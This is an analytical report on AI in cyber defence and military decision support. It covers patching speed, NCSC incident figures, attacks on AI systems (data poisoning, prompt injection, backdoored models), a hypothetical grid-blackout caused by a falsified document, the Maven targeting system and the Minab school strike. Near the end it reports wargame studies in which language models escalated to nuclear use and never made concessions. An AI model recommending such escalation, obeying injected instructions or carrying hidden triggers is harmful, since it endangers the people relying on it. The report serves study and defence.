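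The best evidence that AI can repair software as well as break it comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source software for flaws and wrote patches without human help. According to DARPA, they found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. The systems found more flaws than they fixed, even though the contest rewarded repair. Current models are much stronger, but these are still among the few public figures on both finding and fixing flaws.

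Governments have begun to use AI in the same way on their own software. The pilot of Project DROMOS, an NCSC programme that uses frontier AI to search British government code, found hundreds of possible flaws, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Somebody then has to check each one, write a fix, test it and install it. Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if these later stages take as long as before.

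Defenders' early lead is also temporary. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, defenders with access to a restricted model have roughly that long before attackers can run an equivalent one without safeguards. A browser company can find a flaw, fix it and update most of its users in that time, but a water company that installs updates only during an annual shutdown may not have installed any by then.

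### How long a system stays exposed

The simplest way to compare attack and repair is to count the days between when a working exploit appears and when the patch is installed. Suppose that without AI, an exploit appears five days after a flaw is announced. An office patches its network after 30 days, while a power station operator patches a controller after 180 days because it can be restarted only during planned maintenance. Now suppose that with AI, the exploit appears on the first day and the office patches in 15 days, but the power station's maintenance schedule stays the same.

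| System | Exploit arrives | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network without AI | Day 5 | Day 30 | 25 |
| Office network with AI | Day 1 | Day 15 | 14 |
| Controller without AI | Day 5 | Day 180 | 175 |
| Controller with AI | Day 1 | Day 180 | 179 |

AI reduces exposure only if it saves more days on patching than on building the exploit. In this case it saves the attacker four days. The office becomes safer because its patching is 15 days faster, but the controller becomes slightly less safe because its patching is no faster.

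Four extra days make little difference to a controller that was already exposed for 175. A bigger danger is that AI increases the number of attacks. If attacks per day double, the office faces as many attacks in 14 days of exposure as it previously would have in 28, which is more than it faced in the original 25. The office is better off only if attacks per day rise by less than about 80%. If they double, the controller faces slightly more than twice as many attacks as before, with no faster patching to offset the increase.

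Exposure lasts longer if an attacker finds the flaw before the software's maker does. If the attacker starts using it 20 days before the announcement, the office that patches on day 15 is exposed for 35 days. If the maker finds and fixes the flaw before releasing the software, nobody is exposed. Developers have an advantage here because they can search their own code first and with full access to it. But this doesn't protect old equipment whose maker has gone out of business or no longer supplies updates.

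Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours, not days. This is worth the effort for many office systems, but haste is risky. A faulty update can spread as fast as a good one, as CrowdStrike's did, and an untested patch in a power station could stop the equipment it was meant to protect. The operator of a controller usually gains more by making it harder to reach, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet. A flaw is much less useful to an attacker who first has to break into another network to reach it.

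These numbers are invented, but an operator can replace them with its own. It probably knows when it installed each patch over the past year, and it can look up when attackers first used each flaw. It should make the estimate separately for office computers, servers and industrial controllers, because an average across them would hide the systems that AI leaves worse off.

### What national incident figures can show

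If AI helped attackers more than defenders, one might expect the number of serious incidents to rise. The NCSC's latest figures cover September 2025 to August 2026 and appear in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The previous year's figures come from HSToday, an American security news site, and POST.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
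| Incidents the NCSC handled | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, but incidents that the NCSC classed as nationally significant fell by 61%. These incidents fall in the top three levels of its severity scale, which cover attacks that could, for example, disrupt critical services or affect a large part of the economy. Kaye reported in *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* that in the previous year the number had more than doubled from 89.

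The fall does not show that AI has helped defenders, because the count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. The count also depends on which victims ask for help and how officials grade each case. Because it counts incidents, an attack on one supplier that disrupts fifty hospitals may appear only once. The period also ended in August, just before the NCSC began to see attacks that used the autonomous tools.

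The fall is also hard to reconcile with what the NCSC said during the year. *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'*, published by Infosecurity Magazine, reports that in April 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described the number of nationally significant incidents as "fairly steady". At the previous year's rate of 17 a month, there would have been about 120 by the end of March, compared with the 80 later reported for the whole year. A change in how the NCSC grades incidents could explain the difference.

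Horne later said that more than 200 incidents had affected critical infrastructure and its supporting companies in the year to May 2026. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that about 75% of these were probably linked to states. This count covers a different period from the 80 and includes less serious cases, so the two are not directly comparable.

Surveys include some of the attacks that victims never report to the NCSC. In the British government's survey for 2025–26, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, about the same as the year before and down from 50% in 2023–24, according to Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks*. The share affected by ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, fell from 3% to 1%, but the share that lost revenue or share value because of an attack rose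 from 2% to 5%. Surveys miss intrusions that victims have not noticed, and they usually cannot show whether the attacker used AI.

These figures rule out a large surge in successful attacks on British businesses before the summer of 2026, at least of the kind that victims notice, but they do not show whether the balance has shifted towards attackers. Investigators could provide better evidence by recording, for each incident, whether the attacker used AI, how old the exploited flaw was and how long the attacker took to move from the first computer to the rest of the network.

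### The official forecasts

The NCSC's forecasts are much gloomier than its figures. In its annual review of November 2026, it warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and Horne described "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI for such attacks.

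The Straits Times reports that the NCSC calls it "highly likely" that ransomware with AI-powered malware will be used in an attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, but techUK reports the forecast as only "likely". The difference matters because British intelligence assessments use "likely" for a probability of 55–75% and "highly likely" for 80–90%.

Either way, a single such attack would fulfil the forecast, even if it did little damage. The forecast does not estimate how often attacks will succeed or how long each will interrupt the service, which someone deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know. The NCSC also has a reason to stress the danger, because it wants organisations to spend more on security, although it has access to intelligence that its critics do not.

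AISI's measurements support the expectation of rapid change. In April 2026 British ministers told businesses that the cyber abilities of frontier AI were doubling about every four months, compared with every eight months earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. The faster rate means an eightfold increase in a year, up from less than threefold. AISI measures these abilities by the length of the tasks that models can complete alone. But longer tasks in a test do not translate directly into more breaches, and even expert forecasts are uncertain, since AISI itself failed to predict how soon Zero Energy would fall.

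### Most breaches still exploit basic weaknesses

A common reply to these warnings is that AI is a distraction, because most successful attacks still depend on weak passwords, missing updates and staff who click on the wrong link. The NCSC's evidence largely supports this account of how attacks succeed. None of the AI use it observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. Even state-linked intruders often used flaws that already had a patch. The recent attacks with autonomous tools relied mainly on default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

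The review reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, an attack on a public-facing application or an attack on a remote-access service. This statistic is weaker support than it looks, because the last two categories include attacks through previously unknown flaws. The 88% would include an attack through a new flaw that someone used AI to find in a company's website.

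Basic weaknesses also become more dangerous when searching for them takes almost no effort. A small water company with a default password on one forgotten computer may have been safe for ten years because no skilled attacker thought it worth the trouble. An AI tool can check it along with thousands of others, and the NCSC warns that weaknesses which might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. The company therefore has less time to fix the password, even though the reply is right about what to fix first.

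This is encouraging for organisations that have the money and staff to act, since the remedies are familiar and also work against human attackers. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI in defence, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets. It also warns, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, that automated defence may struggle to keep up with automated attack because mistakes harm defenders more.

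This means a country's average security can improve while some essential functions become easier to disrupt. A government that wants to use AI to strengthen national cyber resilience should therefore direct help to the operators that cannot patch quickly. Haigh advises replacing internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, or taking them offline, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside. A bank can usually afford this, but a small water company may need public money.

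## Protecting the AI, its data and its connections

An operator that installs AI to run or defend its systems also gives attackers a new target. They can feed the AI false information, alter it, steal it or cut its connections. Ordinary security measures, such as controlling who can log in, prevent many of these attacks. Others need defences specific to AI, because an AI can give a wrong answer even when every computer it runs on is working properly.

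### How attackers mislead or disable an AI

Britain's NCSC divides attacks on the way AI models learn and operate into seven classes, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. An attacker can probe a model to learn how it behaves ("model characterisation") or use its answers to infer its training data ("model inversion"). The attacker can also poison the training data, interfere with the training, alter the finished model's files, manipulate the input it receives from people or sensors, or attack the hardware. The goals range from wasting the owner's computing power to planting hidden behaviour.

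These classes leave out jamming and cut cables, which can disable even systems that contain no AI. Anyone protecting a control room or a headquarters has to plan for these threats too.

| Attack | Effect | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | The AI learns or looks up something false | Control who can change the data and record where it came from |
| Prompt injection | The AI follows an outsider's instructions | Give the AI few permissions and check its output before anything acts on it |
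| Deceptive sensor input | The AI misjudges what is physically there | Compare the reading with a different kind of sensor |
| Tampered model | The AI misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular input appears | Verify the model's files, test every update and keep the old version |
| Stolen weights | Attackers can search a private copy for weaknesses | Limit who can reach the weights |
| Jamming | The AI loses its data or its contact with people | Run the AI on the device itself and have a second kind of link |
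| Damage to data centres, power supplies or cables | The AI stops | Spread the equipment over several sites and rehearse working without it |

Data poisoning means corrupting the data an AI learns from or consults so that its output is wrong. Many language-model assistants search a library of documents for each question and base their answer on what they find. That library may be an easier target than the training data, since one altered document can affect the next answer.

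The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) reports that attackers are already poisoning training data, and cites research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims. The true share could be higher, because successful poisoning is difficult to notice, or lower, because some organisations may have counted bad data that nobody corrupted on purpose.

Scanning a library for poisoned documents can miss some of them and wrongly flag many sound ones. Suppose an attacker has altered 5 documents out of 10,000, and a scanner catches 80% of altered documents but also flags 1% of sound ones. Staff would have to check about 104 flagged documents to find 4 altered ones, and the fifth would stay in the library. Comparing each document with a digitally signed original is more reliable, if the publisher's copy is sound.

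Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives commands and data as a single stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. In most other software, programmers can keep the two separate. Developers train models to ignore instructions that appear inside documents and add filters that look for such instructions, but neither measure works every time.

A filter that stops 99% of attempts may still fail against a persistent attacker. If someone tries 200 versions of an attack and each has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. This figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but in practice the attacker learns from each failure and the defender may notice the repeated attempts. A supplier's block rate therefore means little unless the testers could change their attacks after seeing which ones the filter blocked.

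It is safer to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and to limit the AI's permissions so that a successful attack does little harm. The NCSC warns of unintended consequences when a system accepts a model's output without checking it.

Attackers can also deceive an AI by changing what its sensors pick up, for example with false signals or patterns that confuse a camera. This may be harder than laboratory results suggest. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from American military AI and found many of them infeasible, because the attacker would need to know too much and the methods were impractical. That finding offers no reassurance about prompt injection, since putting text in a document that an AI will read can take much less knowledge.

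A tampered model can pass its tests. Thapa and colleagues describe hidden behaviours that training data can plant in a model and that appear only under particular conditions. A test that never creates those conditions will not reveal them. Checking the model's hash would reveal changes made to its file after the hash was recorded, but not a behaviour that was already there.

An attacker who steals a model's weights can practise attacks on it in private until one works. Limiting access to the weights makes theft harder, but an attacker who can send the model enough questions may be able to build a rough copy from the answers. Limiting the number of questions makes this copying harder. Neither measure protects an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. An operator that chooses such a model should assume that attackers are studying it too.

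Jamming mainly affects military systems that rely on radio links or satellite navigation. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes drones that can navigate without a satellite signal by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. But small drones have little room for computers and batteries, which limits the AI they can carry.

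A power company faces a similar choice about where to run its AI. If the AI runs in a distant data centre, a cut cable or a failed cooling system can stop it. CISA advises operators to ask suppliers whether a product can run on the operator's own premises or without constant internet access. Running the AI on site removes the dependence on the cable, but the operator then has to secure and maintain the equipment.

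The experts Kunertova consulted thought the most likely attacks on military AI were blinding the sensors on surveillance aircraft and satellites, confusing the AI with misinformation, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They rated people as more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computers, because attackers can trick staff into giving them access.

### A false document in a power grid's control room

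Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, use a hypothetical case to show how several of these weaknesses can combine. A company that runs an electricity grid buys an AI assistant to help its staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. The assistant consults engineering manuals, incident records, notes on the grid's layout, suppliers' advisories and company procedures. An attacker corrupts one of these sources before it reaches the company. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe, and a tired operator who is short of time and facing too many alarms accepts it.

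Suppose two power lines supply a city, each carrying 400 megawatts, and either can safely carry 600. An attacker has altered a technical note to give the limit as 900. During a storm, one line shows signs of a fault. The operator's AI assistant advises switching it off for checks, on the grounds that the other line can carry the full 800 megawatts. The operator agrees, the second line overloads, its protective equipment disconnects it, and the city loses power.

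Labels such as "data poisoning" and "supply-chain compromise" each describe part of this attack. According to Thapa and colleagues, these labels do not explain how one false document makes the whole system fail. The group therefore describes the risk along five dimensions, and the case involves all of them.

"Capability emergence" covers what AI newly allows attackers and defenders to do. Here AI might help the attacker write a technical note that an engineer would believe. "Infiltration pathways" are the routes by which corrupted material gets in. In this case it arrives through a supplier's documents, so the attacker never has to break into the grid company. "Cross-system propagation" is the spread of the failure. Other software may reuse the false limit, and the loss of both lines puts more strain on neighbouring parts of the grid.

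"Control authority" concerns who determines the outcome in practice. The operator could have refused the advice, but had no time to check it and no obvious reason to doubt it. "Response capacity" is the organisation's ability to detect the problem, contain it and recover. Engineers might spend hours inspecting the lines before anyone suspected the note, and the company and its supplier might each expect the other to investigate.

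The case is useful mainly as a list of places to stop an attack. The blackout happens only if the false note gets into the library, the assistant uses it, the operator accepts the advice and nothing blocks the order, so the company can prevent it by intervening at any of these points. The case cannot show that the framework is right, since the group wrote it as an illustration. There is also less research on the later stages of an attack. Of the 226 sources in the review, 65 dealt with how attackers get in, 40 with control and 35 with the response.

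Thapa and colleagues also want operators to measure the time from the start of an incident until someone has contained it, as well as how accurately and quickly software detects it. Suppose a monitoring program flags the assistant's advice as suspicious within two seconds, but an analyst needs ten minutes to confirm the problem and another five to reach the control room. If the operator acts on the advice after four minutes, the warning comes too late. It would be better to hold back flagged advice until someone has checked it, although in a real emergency the delay could also do harm.

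### Applying the allied principles to the control room

The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 has four principles for AI in operational technology. Operators should understand the particular risks of AI, use it only where there is a good case for it, make named people responsible for governing and testing it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

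The second principle raises a doubt about the grid assistant, because CISA advises operators to consider whether an established tool would meet the need before they choose a more complex one. An ordinary search of the company's manuals would find a line's limit without generating advice. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. On a strict reading, the assistant could show the operator the right page but should not recommend which line to switch off.

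If the company keeps the assistant, it can start by putting the computers that control the power lines on their own network, with the assistant outside it. The assistant still needs readings from the grid, and CISA prefers that the control network push these out rather than give the assistant standing access to collect them. Data that goes on to the business network should travel one way only, through a holding area that records what passes. An intruder who takes over the assistant can then read the data but has no route back to the switches.

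This separation would not have prevented the blackout, because the false limit came in with the documents and the operator then acted on the bad advice in the control network. The company therefore also needs to restrict which commands the control system will accept.

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. The grid assistant doesn't control equipment, so it is more useful to restrict the switching order itself, whoever gives it. A conventional program could check each order against limits stored in a separate database that the assistant's document supplier cannot change. It would calculate that the second line was about to carry 800 megawatts, above its limit of 600, and refuse the order. The check works only if the two sets of limits are separate. If engineers copy figures into the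 database from the same technical notes, both will contain the false limit.

Independent safety equipment is the last protection. The guidance does not list it as a separate measure, but tells operators to check an AI's output against other sensors, including human senses, and to make sure any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. In a power grid, protective devices measure the current in each line and disconnect the line if the current is dangerous. These devices should work without the AI, and the AI should not be able to change their settings.

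| Measure | If an intruder takes over the assistant | If the assistant gives bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks and one-way data | The intruder cannot reach the switches | No effect |
| Checks on switching orders | Refuse a dangerous order if the intruder finds another way in | Refuse the order to switch off the first line |
| Independent protective equipment | Disconnects an overloaded line | Disconnects the overloaded line, but the city still loses power |
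| Return to conventional control | Staff can disconnect the assistant and carry on | Helps only once somebody doubts the advice |

The protective equipment works as intended in this case, but the blackout still happens because the equipment cuts off the supply to stop the line from overheating and perhaps injuring someone. A company that relies on safety equipment alone can therefore protect people and machinery without being resilient.

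The assistant's library needs protection against theft as well as tampering. CISA singles out network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents as especially valuable to attackers, and they stay valuable for years because the equipment changes slowly. To be useful, the grid assistant needs many of these documents in one place. Readings such as voltages normally lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them. The company's contract should therefore state whether the supplier may train models on the company's data. CISA also recommends that suppliers tell customers if they find signs that an AI can give improper advice, and that the operator be able to turn AI features off.

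Large companies can negotiate such terms more easily than small ones. A rural water company buying a standard product may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. One-way links also prevent suppliers from remotely repairing equipment in the control network.

### Whether AI creates new kinds of weakness

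Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Kunertova concludes that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that differ in kind from existing cyber risks. Spies stole files and armies jammed radios long before AI. In this view, AI changes the consequences of such attacks. Once commanders rely on AI to understand a crisis and choose a response, an attack on its data can leave them unable to do either.

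RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, published in September 2026, adds that a government may be unable to tell an attack on its AI from a malfunction, and may blame a rival for a fault in its own software. Detailed records of what the AI received and produced would make that mistake less likely.

Thapa and colleagues argue that the change is more fundamental, because frontier AI undermines assumptions on which infrastructure security has long relied: that systems behave within known bounds, that operational networks are separate, that owners can see what their components contain, and that decisions happen at a human pace. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* also describes the vulnerabilities of AI as "novel", though it advises organisations to consider them alongside ordinary threats.

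The Atlantic Council carried out Kunertova's study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which funded it. The work began with published sources and expert interviews. Policy specialists and scholars then met for a closed workshop in Washington, where they challenged the early findings and ranked possible responses to a hypothetical drone attack on the Baltic region. The final stage was developing a set of scenarios for the coming decade.

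This method can show what well-informed people worry about, and a workshop can expose unquestioned assumptions. It cannot rule out a kind of vulnerability, because the results would not include an attack that no participant thought of. Kunertova does not say how many people took part, and the workshop was off the record, so outsiders cannot judge how much technical knowledge informed its conclusions.

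In the scenario Kunertova considers most plausible, AI is assumed to bring no qualitatively new vulnerabilities. In a less likely one, armed forces adopt AI so quickly that it "creates new vulnerabilities" by limiting people's role. Both scenarios describe possible futures, so neither is evidence of what AI does now.

Thapa and colleagues used their judgement to sort other people's research, and did not measure attacks either. Little of that research covers failures that spread between systems. Their detailed findings are closer to Kunertova's than their opening claim suggests. They treat data poisoning, model theft and automation bias as old problems that frontier AI makes worse. They consider other problems new, including AI that acts faster than people can check it, AI agents that coordinate the stages of an attack, and protective AI that amplifies the disturbance it was meant to stop.

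The grid case fits Kunertova's view quite well. Thirty years ago, an attacker could have put a false limit in a printed manual, and a hurried operator might have followed it. Separate networks would not have helped then either. The attack is more dangerous with an assistant, which can give the false figure to every operator who asks, in a confidently worded answer that may not show where the figure came from.

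Prompt injection is harder to describe as an old problem. Attackers have long hidden commands in the text they type into websites, but programmers can reliably prevent this by making the database treat everything a user types as data. Language models have no equivalent remedy. Hidden behaviour in a model is similarly hard to fix. An engineer can find and correct a faulty line of ordinary code, but a model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers, so the owner may have to replace the whole model.

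Whether existing defences stop an attack matters more to defenders than whether the attack is new. Existing defences work against stolen files, altered documents and cut cables, and Kunertova is right that most attacks on AI are of this kind. They do not reliably stop prompt injection or reveal hidden behaviour. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC considers standard security controls the foundation but finds that many AI-specific defences are not yet mature or widely used.

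A grid company with money for only one improvement should probably control who can change its technical documents and limits. A filter against prompt injection would not have caught the false note, because the note contained a wrong number rather than an instruction.

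## Setting limits on military decision support

False data can lead a military headquarters to kill people who are not legitimate targets, so commanders must decide which tasks decision-support software may influence. The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the programme behind it began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage for objects of interest. The software now helps with most of the steps between spotting a target and striking it.

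### From sensor data to an order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven supports the steps from detecting a target to striking it. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and mark possible targets with yellow boxes. Maven shows these detections on one map alongside intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces. A user can then pick a target, compare the weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Language models answer questions about this material and suggest courses of action.

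| Stage | What the system does | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Brings in images, signals and reports | A sensor misses something, or a report is years old |
| Detection | Labels objects such as vehicles | The model mistakes one object for another |
| Combination | Links each detection to existing records about the place | Two databases disagree and the system uses the wrong one |
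| Ranking | Puts targets or courses of action in order | The ranking favours targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter |
| Matching | Suggests a weapon and a unit | The estimate of civilians nearby is too low |
| Approval | Shows the options to a person | The person has too little time, or assumes that somebody else has checked |
| Order and assessment | Sends the order and collects evidence of the result | The situation has changed, or staff count a mistaken strike as a success |

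An accurate detection can still lead to a bad decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, people were wrong about who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

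### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven comes from exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022, while CSIS places it in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024.

Much of the saving comes from automating data collection. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the programme, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts would. Even if Maven does all the gathering, a team of 20 has a third as many hours for analysis. Cukor's percentages are rough, but they suggest that either the software is doing some of the analysis too or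 each target gets less human thought.

The comparison covers staffing and performance in an exercise. It can't show how many mistakes the smaller team would make in a war, when the enemy is trying to deceive it and the targets are real.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 after a month.

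Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials confirmed that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people always make the final decision about what to strike. But the Pentagon and Palantir, which supplies the software, declined to tell Newsmax how well Maven had performed.

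Striking so many targets has not ended the war. Cooper reportedly warned in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

The worst known mistake came on the first day, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* puts the number of children at 123. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the public evidence about the causes comes from unnamed officials. A US official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that Central Command received the findings in April but that the failures went back years and needed further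 examination.

Weapons analysts identified fragments from the Minab school strike as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have, and the United States has not disputed responsibility, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but satellite pictures showed walls, separate entrances and a playground added since then. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes a missed note and unconnected systems.

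The role of AI in the Iran school strike is disputed. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts and an old target list in March. Albergotti argued that AI could have prevented the mistake by comparing old and new satellite pictures. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found too much reliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times, some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

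These accounts are compatible. People failed to update the database, and other people later assumed that the software would detect the outdated data. No published evidence shows that an AI chose the school by itself. The Decoder reports that the language model Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot was apparently not decisive in choosing them.

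Bloomberg's sources also blamed haste and staff cuts. The order for an overwhelming attack left less time for review, and Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work that had once taken hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the school. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and Zee News reports that it has found some anomalies. That supports Albergotti's view that AI can catch such errors, but only if somebody has built and tested the check before the strikes begin.

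Accounts of Israel's systems in Gaza are harder to reconcile. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, while Lavender processes information about people. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine said officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each person, although the army knew that roughly 10% of the marks were wrong, which would be up to 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined every target independently. Outsiders have not had access to records that would settle the matter.

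### Deciding whether a system is fit for a task

In April 2025 CSET published criteria to help commanders decide when to use AI decision support systems. The criteria cover a system's scope, its data, and how well people and the software work together.

Scope means whether the task is well defined and resembles the conditions the AI learned from. What the AI is predicting also matters, because physical laws govern a missile's path but nobody has an accurate model of how an enemy commander will react to one. On data, CSET warns that combat data is scarce and that armies struggle to get accurate figures even about their own forces. The third criterion covers the operator and the software as one system, because a good model can still lead to bad decisions if tired people accept whatever it recommends.

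The criteria separate two tasks that a headquarters might want to give to AI on the same day.

| Criterion | Scheduling tanker aircraft to refuel the day's flights | Predicting whether an enemy government will back down after a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A defined task with known limits on fuel, distance and time | An open question about people who may not have decided yet |
| Data | The air force has figures for its own aircraft, though some may be late | Few similar crises exist, and the enemy hides its intentions |
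| People and software | A planner can check that each aircraft gets enough fuel | Nobody can check the forecast before acting on it, and confident wording may persuade |

The tanker schedule is a good use of AI if the fuel figures are up to date. The prediction fails all three criteria, and more computing power would not fix that, because some of the uncertainty cannot be reduced. A commander could still ask a language model to list ways the enemy might respond, as long as nobody treats the list as a forecast.

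CSET wants commanders to set the time, place and circumstances in which their staff may use a system. A headquarters might allow image recognition to pick out tanks in open desert, for example, but withdraw that permission when the fighting moves into a city. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination, and units would need regular certification. An officer in each unit would record the system's faults and its users' mistakes.

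The criteria have no pass mark, so two commanders could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. A commander under pressure to strike quickly also has a reason to judge the system leniently. It would be safer to set the limits before a crisis and to require a more senior officer's approval to relax them.

### Uses beyond targeting

Some other military uses of AI may offer more benefit for their risk than targeting does. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argued for using AI to supply artillery units with ammunition and to plan a day's air operations.

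Planning air operations takes 72 hours. Staff choose targets, match them to weapons and aircraft, arrange crews and refuelling, and write detailed orders. The target list closes 36 hours before the flights begin, because one late change can affect dozens of other flights. Much of the coordination happens in spreadsheets and slides, which soon stop matching each other. If officers learn that a building is protected and move it to the no-strike list, someone with an old copy may still plan to bomb it. A shared system would reduce that danger and save time.

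Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI is ideally suited to allocating aircraft, because parcel companies already solve similar scheduling problems. They expect allocation to take a few hours, including human review, instead of 12 to 18. They do not expect AI to reliably choose weapons for each target, a task that still takes experienced people. Maven already contains the planned targets, so it could forecast what ammunition each unit will fire, draft the order and plan the delivery. The main obstacle is getting the data, because small units keep much of it in their own spreadsheets and their supply reports are often incomplete.

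These systems do not exist yet, so the savings are estimates. The comparison with parcel companies is also limited, because no enemy is trying to destroy their lorries and falsify their stock records. Still, staff can often correct a wrong delivery, which they can't do with a wrong strike. Commanders can use the hours saved either to check plans more carefully or to attack more often, and the two authors warn that capable software will create pressure to cut both the time and the people.

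### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to measure what language models recommend when a war might start or spread. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

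The models played 21 games, lasting 329 turns in all. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Moves reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move and a simulated accident escalated it.

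Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. In its four games without a deadline, it was usually restrained and won none. In its eight games with a deadline, it always used nuclear weapons and won six. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. But those games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

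The game's rules rewarded aggression. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory, and it had no population to protect. This makes the lack of concessions less surprising.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country that the model was advising and some of the wording. They put each of the resulting 9,514 questions to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Fewer than 2% recommended using them.

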